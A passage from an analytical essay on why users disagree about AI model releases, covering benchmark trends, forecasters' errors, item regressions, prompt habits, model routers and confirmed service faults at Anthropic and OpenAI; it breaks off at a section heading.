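The time horizons lead to a similar conclusion. According to tdo, o3's horizon was 1 hour 32 minutes. METR (2026) puts the doubling time for 2019 to 2025 at 196 days. GPT-5 followed o3 by 113 days, so at that rate its horizon should have been 2 hours 17 minutes, which is exactly what METR measured, though the match is so close partly by luck. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated a shorter doubling time of about 135 days for 2025 alone, and at that rate the horizon should have been about 2 hours 44 minutes. GPT-5 was therefore on the long-run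 trend and perhaps a little below the recent one, and neither comparison supports the view that progress had stopped.

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Latent Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Epoch AI gave it 169 on the index, beating the previous record of 163. Other measures of Astra conflicted, but Epoch AI judged that 169 was within the uncertainty of the trend since the first reasoning models. A rough calculation supports this judgment. GPT-5 scored 150 thirteen months earlier, and adding 14 points a year gives about 165, slightly above the old record and slightly below Astra's score. Someone who compared Astra only with the previous record holder would see a jump of 6 points, or about five months of progress, and might conclude that the field had suddenly sped up.

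### Version numbers and launch claims

GPT-5 scored 28 index points higher than GPT-4, but o3 had already provided 25 of those points. GPT-6 Astra scored 19 points higher than GPT-5, and users already had 13 of those points from other models released before it. A new whole version number is therefore a poor guide to how much a model improves on the ones released just before it.

A small increase in version number can also mislead, by hiding a large gain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimates of the horizon as about 5 hours for Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. That is a 2.4-fold increase in two and a half months, compared with 1.6-fold on the current trend. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, ranging from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the model may not have been above trend. But the best estimate of its gain was larger than GPT-5's gain over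 o3, even though GPT-5 was given a whole new version number.

Companies choose these names for their own reasons, and choose how often to release models. When they release more often, each new model can be a smaller improvement even if overall progress is speeding up. In August 2025 Krietzberg described a shift in the industry "from giant leaps to incremental gains", but Epoch AI calculated that the best score on the index had been rising almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before.

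Launch claims are seldom specific enough to show how much better a new model will be. OpenAI called Astra "our most intelligent and aligned model yet". While models keep improving, a company can call almost every flagship model its most intelligent yet, including one well below trend. Anthropic's promise of a modest improvement for Opus 4.8 was more useful because it gave some idea of the size of the change, and a modest improvement is what six weeks of progress should bring.

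### How well forecasters have done

People who study these trends for a living have made large errors in both directions. In 2025 the boldest forecasts were too high. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast progress, projected that models would score 85% on the software test SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025. A commenter in tdo's thread pointed out that the best score that month was about 75%. Greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments that progress might be fast enough for horizons to reach 8 hours by then, but they reached a little over 2 hours.

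In 2026 several forecasts were too low. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, said that Astra had mastered the third, ARC-AGI-3, about twice as fast as he expected. The best score had gone from under 1% to nearly 100% in six months, although the top result needed a harness adapted to the model. A group of researchers had also forecast how long a task models could do without first writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, they expected this time horizon to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, by the same researchers, put Astra's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, so a change they had expected to take years took about five months.

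*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, noted that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year and predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still about tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not begun by November.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest horizon at the end of the year. Extending the long-run trend gave her somewhat less than 20 hours. She raised this to 24, with a range of 15 to 40, because the pace might have picked up. Seven weeks later, after METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, she wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours.

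So Cotra's forecast that stayed close to the trend was much more accurate than the one she made after a surprising result. The comparison is loose, because she had in mind tasks like those in METR's older set, on which estimates above 16 hours are unreliable, and the 27 hours come from a newer and harder set. She also doubted in March that METR would be able to measure horizons as long as she expected. Even so, an estimate for a single release, with a very wide margin of error, was weak evidence for quadrupling her forecast.

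A trend can still change, and a forecaster who never revises will eventually be wrong. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues responded to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. They called AI's own contribution to this speedup very unexpected, and calculated that it was 5 months ahead of *AI 2027*, the scenario that had looked too fast fifteen months earlier.

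### What users notice

One objection to relying on an index of test scores is that its trend may not help predict whether a particular person will find a new model better at editing letters or planning lessons.

Good evidence supports part of this. METR's November update included work that calls for judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two examples. Models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI similarly warns that the recent acceleration may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check.

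In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam (2026) compared benchmark trends with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI. For September 2026, he estimated from index scores that the best models should have an 80% chance of completing 26.7-hour tasks. That was 133 times OpenAI's figure for real work, which would make the real horizon about 12 minutes. For the same models, the gap was 33 times, so much of the 133-fold gap came from comparing different models. He also converted the benchmark horizons from index scores, and METR did not measure those horizons directly. But even a gap half as large would matter to anyone who expected a model to do a day's work unaided.

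Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale of AI ability has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does for temperature, so nobody can say that a release was a big or small leap in ability as such. This is a good reason not to call a model 1.3 times as good because its horizon is 1.3 times as long. "Above trend" is a narrower claim, since it compares a model's score on one measure with earlier scores on the same measure.

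Users who accept Naam's figures can also still use a trend, since he argues that ability at real work is lower than benchmarks suggest but is still growing, at a slower rate. His rate probably suits people whose work resembles that of OpenAI's researchers, while one closer to METR's suits people who write short programs with clear specifications. Someone with unusual work could keep twenty old tasks and try them on each new release, which would give them a personal trend after a few years.

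Users may not notice each step in a steady upward trend in scores. NiloCK, the Hacker News commenter, could not firmly identify any gain from Opus 4.5 to 4.6, although METR's estimate of the time horizon more than doubled. On tasks well within the older model's horizon, both versions would nearly always have succeeded. By Epoch AI's formula, an increase of 6 index points from 142 to 148 raises the expected score on ARC-AGI from about 33% to 63%. The same increase from 163 to 169, Astra's lead over the previous record, raises it from about 98% to 99%. A user whose tasks are about as hard as those puzzles would see almost no improvement in Astra, even though its score was on trend.

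## Second explanation: users do different work

Users can disagree about a release and all be right, because they use the model for different tasks and a release changes some of its abilities much more than others. People ask language models to prove theorems, draft contracts, plan holidays and keep them company, and each person tries only a tiny part of this range. A user who sees no improvement in Astra because the previous model already did everything they needed is right, and so can be someone who calls the release a leap or someone who calls it a step back.

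Someone who gave Opus 4.8 olympiad problems would have seen a great improvement, while someone who had it run a simulated shop would have seen a steep decline. Both could honestly report strong, opposite opinions without inflated hopes or a faulty memory. On this view, people arguing about whether a model is better usually don't say which tasks they mean.

A new model can perform the same as the old one on a user's tasks, fail at some tasks the old one could do, or respond badly to prompts that used to work well.

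### Tasks that leave no room for improvement

The programmer Victor Taelin, who had called GPT-5 a leap, kept a private set of test prompts. It contained puzzles in the lambda calculus (a formal language for describing computation), questions about bugs, and small apps to write in one go. When he first tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, it solved them all. His prompts had reached their ceiling, the point at which a model does a task so well that the task can't be used to distinguish it from a better model.

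Taelin's only harder test was his current project, a program he wanted to run faster. Opus 4.8 had worked on it for eight hours and sped up most of his speed tests by 6% to 34%. Fable 5 worked for two hours, sped up one test by 1,770% and at least doubled the speed of four others. It also found a subtle bug in code he had written himself. He had not yet checked that the faster program was correct. Even so, users whose work resembled the test prompts would have described a very different release from users whose work resembled the project.

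A new model can improve only slightly on tasks the old one already does well. Suppose the old model completes 98% of some kind of task. Even a perfect successor would complete only two more in every hundred. A user who tries ten such tasks has an 82% chance (0.98^10) of picking only tasks that the old model could also do.

Users also can't see progress on tasks that are still far too hard. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked two versions of the Chinese model Qwen 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten times each. On 67% of the questions, both versions were right every time or both were wrong every time. A user whose work consisted of such questions would truthfully report no difference between the versions.

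A model can also improve by too little to be useful. In *Are better models better?* (January 2025), the technology analyst Benedict Evans wondered how he would tell whether each week's new model was an improvement. For pictures or advertising copy, quality is a matter of degree and mistakes are easy to spot. Other tasks have one right answer. Evans asked GPT-4o how many people worked as elevator operators in the United States in 1980. The census figure is 21,982, but GPT-4o got it wrong even after he gave it the document and told it where to look. A model somewhat more likely to be right would not have helped, because he would still have had to look up the number himself.

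Suppose checking a model's answers takes as long as doing the work, and a user will stop checking only when the model is right 99% of the time. This user saves no time when accuracy rises from 80% to 95%, but saves nearly all of it when accuracy rises from 95% to 99%. Companies have since replaced the models that Evans tried, several times over, but users still face a threshold like this wherever mistakes are serious and hard to spot.

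### Gains that hide losses

An item regression is a task that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, even though the new one is better on average. Image recognition researchers measured these regressions, which they call negative flips, before chatbots were common. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) trained the same network twice on the same images, changing only the random starting point. Both versions were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. If each version were right on half of those images, replacing one with the other would leave average accuracy unchanged but cause new mistakes on about 5% of all the images.

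*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) found similar regressions in language models. The researchers gave Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 the same extra training in choosing the sensible ending for a short text. Their accuracy was almost the same, 72.7% for Llama 1 and 72.9% for Llama 2. But on 10.3% of the items, Llama 1 was right and Llama 2 was wrong.

Newer models show the same pattern. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) studied five updates of small models that anyone can download. The table shows their results on 3,000 difficult multiple-choice questions. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

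| Update | Change in accuracy | Questions lost | Questions gained (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6 points | 277 | 259 |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | +1.8 points | 234 | 288 |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | +2.1 points | 365 | 428 |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | +8.2 points | 274 | 520 |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +14.2 points | 217 | 643 |

The number of questions lost varied much less than the number gained. Even Gemma 2, which improved by far the most, failed about a quarter of the questions its predecessor had answered correctly. After a small update, the losses nearly equal the gains, so users should split almost evenly over whether it helped.

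Some of these changes are probably due to luck. The models had to choose an option without reasoning first, and the old versions were right less than half the time, so one version would sometimes guess right where the other guessed wrong. When the models could write out their working on grade-school mathematics, Qwen 3 failed only 31 of the 1,196 problems that Qwen 2.5 had solved.

Cacioli reduced the role of luck by asking every question ten times. Between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, accuracy improved on 306 of the 2,000 questions by more than measurement error could explain, and got worse on 254. These changes mostly cancelled out, leaving an overall gain of 2.8 points. On the questions that changed, the number of correct answers typically shifted by nine out of ten, so for most of them one version was nearly always right and the other nearly always wrong.

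### Ten tasks each

A small example shows how much disagreement this can produce. Suppose a new model raises accuracy from 80% to 85%. Out of every 100 tasks, it gains 10 that the old model failed, loses 5 that the old model completed, and leaves the other 85 unchanged. Each user tries both models on 10 tasks drawn independently from the same pool. The chance that a user sees *g* gains and *l* losses is

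10! / (*g*! · *l*! · (10 − *g* − *l*)!) × 0.10^*g* × 0.05^*l* × 0.85^(10 − *g* − *l*)

A user sees no net change when gains and losses are equal:

| Gains and losses | Calculation | Share of users |
|---|---|---|
| None of either | 0.85^10 | 19.7% |
| One of each | 90 × 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.85^8 | 12.3% |
| Two of each | 1,260 × 0.10^2 × 0.05^2 × 0.85^6 | 1.2% |
| Three or more of each | | under 0.1% |

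These add up to about 33%. The combinations with more gains than losses add up to 48%, and those with more losses than gains make up the remaining 19%. So even if every user counted correctly, nearly one in five would find the better model worse, and fewer than half would find it better.

Users are split even more evenly if they mind losses more than they welcome gains. About 40% of users run into at least one task that used to work and now fails. If a loss weighs 2.25 times as much as a gain, which is the estimate from gambles over money, 42% of users feel better off, 38% feel worse off and 20% notice nothing. With the lower estimate of 1.49 from studies of consumer brands, 48% feel better off, 32% feel worse off and 20% notice nothing.

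Real updates can divide users even more. In Sheng and Lu's figures for Qwen 2.5 to 3, about 14% of the questions were gains and 12% were losses. If each user had ten such questions, about 43% of users would see a net gain, 25% no net change and 33% a net loss.

The users in the example all draw tasks from the same pool, and they disagree because ten tasks are too few. If each user tried 100 tasks instead, nearly nine in ten would see a net gain and fewer than one in ten a net loss. This kind of disagreement should fade as people use the model more.

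The disagreement will not fade if each user's tasks resemble one another. A lawyer's tasks are usually all legal, so a model that has become worse at law may fail several of them for the same reason. Cacioli found that Qwen 3 improved in economics, physics and psychology but got worse at law, while Llama 3.1 improved in economics, law and psychology but got worse at physics. The longer they used Qwen 3, the surer a lawyer would become that it was worse and a psychologist that it was better.

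The differences in work can be much smaller than those between professions. In *Test Before You Deploy*, a small exploratory study, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) gave 25 programming prompts to several Claude models. Code for databases and for logging users in stayed reliable from one model to the next, but tasks that required data in a strict format did not. For example, Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in information that nobody had requested, and Opus 4.6 failed tasks that involved processing a list of items. Two programmers could therefore have disagreed about these releases if one mostly wrote database code and the other needed strictly formatted data.

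Regressions also matter most to users whose tasks the old model always did correctly, because the new one can only match it or do worse. Many experienced users have probably spent months finding out which jobs a model does reliably and now give it only those, so a new release can easily disappoint them and is unlikely to impress them.

The regression rate may depend on how the company made the new model. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, tested successive versions of several models at grading search results. Between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, part of a quick series of refinements by Google, the regression rate was only 2.3%. Larger overhauls disrupted grading far more. Item regressions are therefore a weaker explanation for loud complaints about a release that only refines the previous model.

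### Habits that fit the old model

Users also learn how to phrase requests to a model and which of its answers to check, and an update can make that knowledge out of date.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested the first kind of knowledge in an online game. Players judged whether each of 150 objects was defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. Accepting good advice earned 4 cents, and accepting bad advice cost 16. Players could also pay for a perfect check of the object, for no net gain or loss. Always accepting Marvin's advice earned nothing on average, so to make money, players had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, which might be all the blue squares.

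Halfway through, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. Players did better if the improved Marvin made no new kinds of mistake. If it made mistakes on different objects than before, players did worse than they would have with the less accurate Marvin, because they had to relearn which objects it got wrong.

A player who knows exactly when to trust the old Marvin accepts 80 correct recommendations in every 100 and earns $3.20. Suppose that after the update, all 15 remaining errors fall on objects for which this player has learned to trust Marvin. Of the 80 recommendations the player accepts, 65 are now right and earn $2.60, while 15 are wrong and cost $2.40. The player's earnings fall to 20 cents even though Marvin has improved. In a medical example from Bansal and colleagues, a doctor has learned to trust a system's predictions about elderly patients, and the developer replaces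 it with a more accurate system that errs on those patients.

A chatbot's errors don't follow a rule as simple as "blue squares", so its users probably have a vaguer sense of when it fails, and less precise knowledge to lose when the model changes. But they still learn workarounds. Echterhoff and colleagues argue that even a change from one wrong answer to another can annoy people who had learned to cope with the first. An accuracy score would not reflect that change, since both answers count as wrong.

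The best evidence on prompts comes from image generation. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024), Jahani, Manning and colleagues asked 1,893 people to reproduce a picture as closely as they could in ten attempts. They randomly assigned people to OpenAI's DALL-E 2 or its more capable successor, DALL-E 3, without telling them which. They later ran both groups' prompts on both models. The table shows how much closer the images came to the target than those DALL-E 2 made from its own users' prompts. Identical pictures would have a similarity score of 1.

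| | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts written for DALL-E 2 | 0 | +0.0084 |
| Prompts written for DALL-E 3 | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

Running old prompts on DALL-E 3 produced only about half of the improvement. The other half came from prompts people wrote while seeing what DALL-E 3 could do, which were 24% longer and gave no clear benefit on the old model. Having GPT-4 rewrite people's prompts removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage, because GPT-4 often added details or changed what people meant.

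If the same holds for text, someone who pastes a favourite prompt into a new model on launch day may see only half of the available improvement. That would explain a lukewarm first impression, but not a hostile one, since old prompts still produced better results on the new model. The experiment covers only one upgrade, in 2023, and nobody in it switched models. It compares people who learned on DALL-E 2 with people who learned on DALL-E 3. People with months of habits to undo might adapt more slowly.

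Yu and colleagues found a case in which keeping an old prompt after changing models made the results much worse. They asked models to grade how relevant a passage was to a search, and counted how often the grade exactly matched a human's. With one prompt, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini cut the matches from 55.8% to 35.6%. With another, which broke the judgement into a list of questions, the same replacement raised them from 39.0% to 45.1%. If two companies had made this switch, one with each prompt, the first could have reported a large decline and the second a modest improvement.

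The prompt may not be the only reason GPT-5 Mini did worse, because even its better result was below GPT-4o Mini's. Nobody wrote a new prompt for GPT-5 Mini, so the results don't show whether one would have let it match GPT-4o Mini.

Yu and colleagues also examined why newer versions of Gemini Flash made mistakes where older ones had been right. With the simpler prompt, the most common fault was giving too much weight to one keyword or requirement, which happened in 31% of these cases. In another 14%, the newer version applied the criteria too strictly. Similarly, if users have learned to repeat instructions firmly because an older model kept ignoring them, a model that follows instructions more closely may overdo what they ask.

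Because of these habits, opinions of a new model should improve over time as people learn how to use it. Getting used to a better model has the opposite effect. A change of opinion in the weeks after a release therefore does not show which effect caused it, and may reflect only a change in the user's tasks.

### Taste as part of the work

A single release can make a model better at coding and worse at writing fiction or keeping someone company. A programmer who wants a function that passes its tests can judge the model by running them. Someone who wants a story in a particular voice needs the model to get that voice right, and someone who wants company needs it to be warm.

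Some users gave this explanation when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) quotes a Reddit user who accepted that GPT-5 was designed to be stronger at complex reasoning and coding, but objected that "not all of us need a pro coding model". This user relied on GPT-4o for creative collaboration, roleplay and emotional nuance, and said GPT-5 felt different enough to interfere with their work. Willison mainly used ChatGPT for research and programming, and admitted that emotional nuance "is not a characteristic I would know how to test!" He and the Reddit user could have reached opposite verdicts on GPT-5 because they used it for different work, even if they agreed on how well it did each kind.

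Steve Yegge's complaint about how Opus 4.8 reviewed his post may reflect the kind of work he was doing, since he wanted to keep what was bold and funny. A lawyer checking a contract might want the caution he disliked. In one experiment, people's preferences between models reversed when the prompts were personalised.

But counting taste as part of the work can make this explanation impossible to disprove. If two people disagree about the same story, a defender of the explanation can always say that they wanted different things and so were doing different work. Taste should therefore count only if users could have stated it before they saw the answers, as with "Keep my jokes," a requirement that anyone can check. A user who says "It just feels flatter" may be perceiving a real difference, but the reaction could equally come from disappointment or from knowing the model's name.

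### Opposite verdicts on the same answers

The clearest evidence against this explanation would be users who reach opposite conclusions about the same outputs. Suppose two programmers compare the same ten pairs of answers from an old and a new model, and agree beforehand that they want short, working code. If one finds the new model much better and the other finds it much worse, differences in their work cannot be the reason.

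Having users judge the same answers helps estimate how much of their disagreement comes from differences in their tasks. If two randomly chosen users disagree about a release 45% of the time when each judges it on their own tasks, but only 10% of the time when they judge the same answers, differences in their tasks explain most of the disagreement. If they still disagree about the same answers 40% of the time, those differences explain very little. Blind tests of GPT-4o against GPT-5 provide some evidence of this kind.

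Having users exchange tasks would also test this explanation. If it is right, a lawyer who finds a new model worse and a psychologist who finds it better should each reverse their verdict after trading work, as long as each can recognise a good answer in the other's field.

Readers can rarely apply either test to an argument on a forum, because people post their verdicts much more often than the prompts and answers behind them. Theo disagreed with Yegge about Opus 4.8, but he was describing his own experience with the model, and he might have disliked the review of Yegge's post just as much as Yegge did.

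## Third explanation: the service itself differed

Yegge and Theo may not have been using quite the same Opus 4.8. Two people can send the same request under the same model name and get answers from different systems, because the company decides which variant responds, how much work it does, what instructions it receives and which machines it runs on. The company can change any of these without announcing a release, so users who get different answers may have no way to tell why.

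The best argument for this explanation is that companies have confirmed it. Users of Anthropic's models complained for weeks in August 2025, and again in March and April 2026, that the answers had got worse. Both times the company traced many of the complaints to faults or changes of its own, after its tests had shown nothing wrong.

### How one name can cover different services

A router like ChatGPT's can send one question to a stronger variant of a model and the next to a weaker one. Usage limits can have a similar effect. *The Silent Model Downgrade Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that subscribers to two of ChatGPT's paid plans got 160 messages from GPT-5.5 every three hours, after which a weaker "mini" model answered while the screen still showed GPT-5.5. OpenAI's help pages described the switch, but a user who hadn't read them would have noticed only that the answers got worse. Someone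 who sent 240 messages in three hours would have received a third of the answers from the mini model, while someone who sent 160 or fewer would have received none from it.

Default settings matter because most people keep them. In Claude Code, the effort setting affects how long the model thinks, how many files it reads, how many tools it uses and how many steps it takes before checking back (Hallie, 2026, *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*). Most applications also add a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user doesn't see, to every conversation. A change to the default effort level or the system prompt can make a model seem lazier or more abrupt overnight.

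Companies often update harnesses, and an update can introduce a fault. Thariq, a member of the Claude Code team, confirmed in an online discussion that a fault introduced on 26 January 2026 had stayed in the program for two days.

The hardware can differ too. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and each kind needs its own software. The company aims for equal quality on all of them, but InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Philipp Schmid, a Google DeepMind engineer, who wondered whether the flexibility of using several kinds of chip was worth the added difficulty.

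Many users suspect that companies deliberately serve a new model at full quality for a few days to make a good impression, then save money by storing its numbers less precisely. Anthropic denies doing anything like this and says it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

### The GPT-5 router

GPT-5 was several models in ChatGPT, though many users assumed at launch that it was one. Goldman (2025) reports in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that OpenAI's system card listed a main model, a thinking model, smaller versions of both, and a more powerful "pro" version. A router chose the model for users, who had previously picked from a menu that Altman called a "very confusing mess".

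GPT-5 did not consistently send the same question to the same model. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, found that it treated one of his harder problems as easy about two-thirds of the time. If two people had each asked that question once, there was a 44% chance (2 × 1/3 × 2/3) that only one of them would get the thinking model. Mollick wrote that people who asked "GPT-5" sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst, and that it could switch in the middle of a conversation.

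The service also changed from day to day. Mowshowitz noted that the router was broken at first and that OpenAI imposed severe temporary limits, which many people thought were permanent. OpenAI then fixed the router and raised the limits, and by 9 August users could check which model had answered them. A review from launch day and one from the following week could therefore describe very different products.

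The router cannot explain all the disagreement. Paying users could select the thinking model themselves, and they still disagreed about it. Eleanor Berger called it almost certainly the best AI available, while Richard Knoche found it far too slow and preferred Claude. Edwin Hayward, who used GPT-5 through the API (the connection that lets other programs use a model), compared it to a lottery in which he sometimes got a programming genius and sometimes a model that could barely follow his code. The API had no router, so the variation he saw must have had another cause, perhaps chance. William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI, told Goldman that people were upset because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was not noticeable. That would have been a problem regardless of the router.

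### What Anthropic found in 2025

In August and early September 2025, users reported that Claude was giving worse and less consistent answers. On 9 September, Anthropic's incident page *Model output quality* (2025) acknowledged faults affecting "a small percentage" of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A week later, Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) described three overlapping faults.

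The first sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. It began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work among its servers made it much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests.

A fault that affects a small share of requests can reach a large share of users. If it affects 0.8% of requests, someone who sends 45 separate requests has about a 30% chance of hitting it at least once. Anthropic found that about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong server. Once that happened, their next messages usually went there too, so one programmer could have repeated trouble while a colleague had none.

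Users' experience also depended on where they bought access. At its peak, the fault affected 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and less than 0.0004% on Google's. One programmer who used Claude Code through Google's service said he had never noticed any decline. His report and many of the complaints were probably both accurate.

The second fault made some servers insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or errors into code. The third was harder to find. A model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software then picks from the most likely ones. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate method of finding them. On Google's chips, this method sometimes returned completely wrong results and left out the best next token. A workaround had hidden the problem since December 2024, but engineers removed it in late August because they believed they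 had fixed the cause. After that, the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

### What Anthropic found in 2026

The complaints in spring 2026 were mainly about Claude Code. Stella Laurenzo, a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD, analysed 6,852 of its session files, containing 234,760 tool calls. She concluded that Claude now went straight to editing without first reading files and gathering context. LeadDev quotes her as writing that it could no longer "be trusted to perform complex engineering". Fortune (2026) reported that some users cancelled their subscriptions, and some said they felt "gaslit" by the company's response.

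The head of the Claude Code team, who posts as bcherny, disputed part of Laurenzo's analysis. He said a change in February had hidden the model's thinking from the screen but had not reduced it.

On 23 April Anthropic published a fuller explanation, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. It traced the complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products, and said the API had worked normally throughout. The table lists these changes alongside the earlier faults.

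| Dates | What changed | Who was exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August to mid-September 2025 | Requests went to the wrong servers | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Stray characters and errors in code | Some users of Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 |
| Late August to 12 September 2025 | The likeliest next token sometimes disappeared | Some users of Haiku 3.5, and probably of Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |
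| 26 to 28 January 2026 | A fault in the harness | Claude Code users |
| 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Default effort fell from high to medium | Users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 who kept the default |
| 26 March to 10 April 2026 | The harness discarded the model's earlier reasoning | Users of the same models who returned to a session after more than an hour |
| 16 to 20 April 2026 | The system prompt demanded short replies | Users of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

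Anthropic has not published the share of requests that any of the 2026 changes affected.

Anthropic lowered the default effort because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long at high effort that the program seemed to have frozen, and its tests suggested that medium effort was much faster and only slightly less intelligent. A dialog box told users about the change, but most of them kept the new default even after Anthropic added more reminders. The model reads fewer files at lower effort, so this change could account for some of what Laurenzo saw.

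The lost reasoning was caused by a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation so that the model can refer back to why it made each edit. To save money, Anthropic decided to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after an hour away. Instead, the program cleared it at every turn for the rest of the session. The model had less and less record of its own reasons, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. Users who finished each job in one sitting would not have seen the problem.

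The request for short replies limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic called the request's effect on the model's intelligence "outsized", and later measured a 3% drop in performance on one of its evaluations. A drop of that size would be hard to notice in four days of ordinary work. But Anthropic introduced the request on the day it released Opus 4.7, so everyone who tried the new model in Claude Code that weekend judged it with the request in place.

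InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the problems users saw varied widely depending on when they used the program and which features they relied on. Several real faults can produce contradictory complaints that look as if users imagined them.

### Why the company's tests showed nothing

Anthropic admitted, in a passage Willison quotes, that its evaluations in 2025 "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting". One reason was that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If it notices and corrects an error in its code, the task still passes the test, but the user has seen the error and waited longer for the result.

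Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, especially those that users had not reported. Negative reports rose sharply on 29 August, the day a change to the servers made the first fault more common. Because the change was routine, Anthropic did not immediately connect it with the complaints.

In 2026 Anthropic's staff often used a different version of Claude Code from the one customers had. Two unrelated experiments hid the lost reasoning from staff, and the fault appeared only in sessions left idle, which never happens in an ordinary test. Anthropic had tested the request for short replies for several weeks, but it found the drop only when it later ran a broader set of evaluations.

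Anthropic has since promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems its customers use, and to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code.

### Complaints without a matching fault

OpenAI had a similar wave of complaints about Codex after it launched the model GPT-5-Codex in September 2025, but its investigation found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how a team spent a week looking for possible causes and testing them one by one. The team switched all OpenAI staff to the setup that customers used, sorted through more than 100 reports a day and ran evaluations on every version of the program since 0.40.

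It did find several small problems. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and the team removed it. A fault that made the model switch languages mid-answer had affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The team also found that results get worse each time Codex replaces a conversation with a summary, which it does when the conversation fills the model's working memory. A growing share of sessions used these summaries, and people were also connecting more tools to Codex. Some users were therefore probably getting worse results because they had changed how they used Codex, even though the model was the same.

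Even a careful investigation can miss a fault, so a company's statement that it looked and found nothing is weaker evidence than it sounds. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the developer johnzfitch, reports that a security change slowed or disrupted Codex from version 0.43, released on 1 October 2025. OpenAI published its findings a month later, and the versions it had tested included 0.43. The developer reported the cause on 8 January 2026, and a fix followed the next day. It is unclear how many users the problem affected.

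### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

An older dispute shows how a real change can look like a loss of ability. In July 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They asked both versions whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many users saw this as proof that GPT-4 had become worse, as they had been saying for months.

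The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied within days, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. The March version tended to answer yes and the June version no, so the test could not show whether either version could tell primes from other numbers. The programs had failed mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code, and the researchers had tried to run the marks with the code. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the model's behaviour had changed, but that this did not show it had lost any capability.

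Chen and colleagues then added non-prime numbers to the test. The March version scored 84% and the June version 51%, about what it would score by always answering no. They attributed part of the decline to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when asked. The critics were right about the first test, but the model's answers had still got worse for anyone who relied on that prompt. A different prompt might have restored the ability, but that may not matter to a user whose existing prompt has stopped working.

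### Astra on Monday and Tuesday

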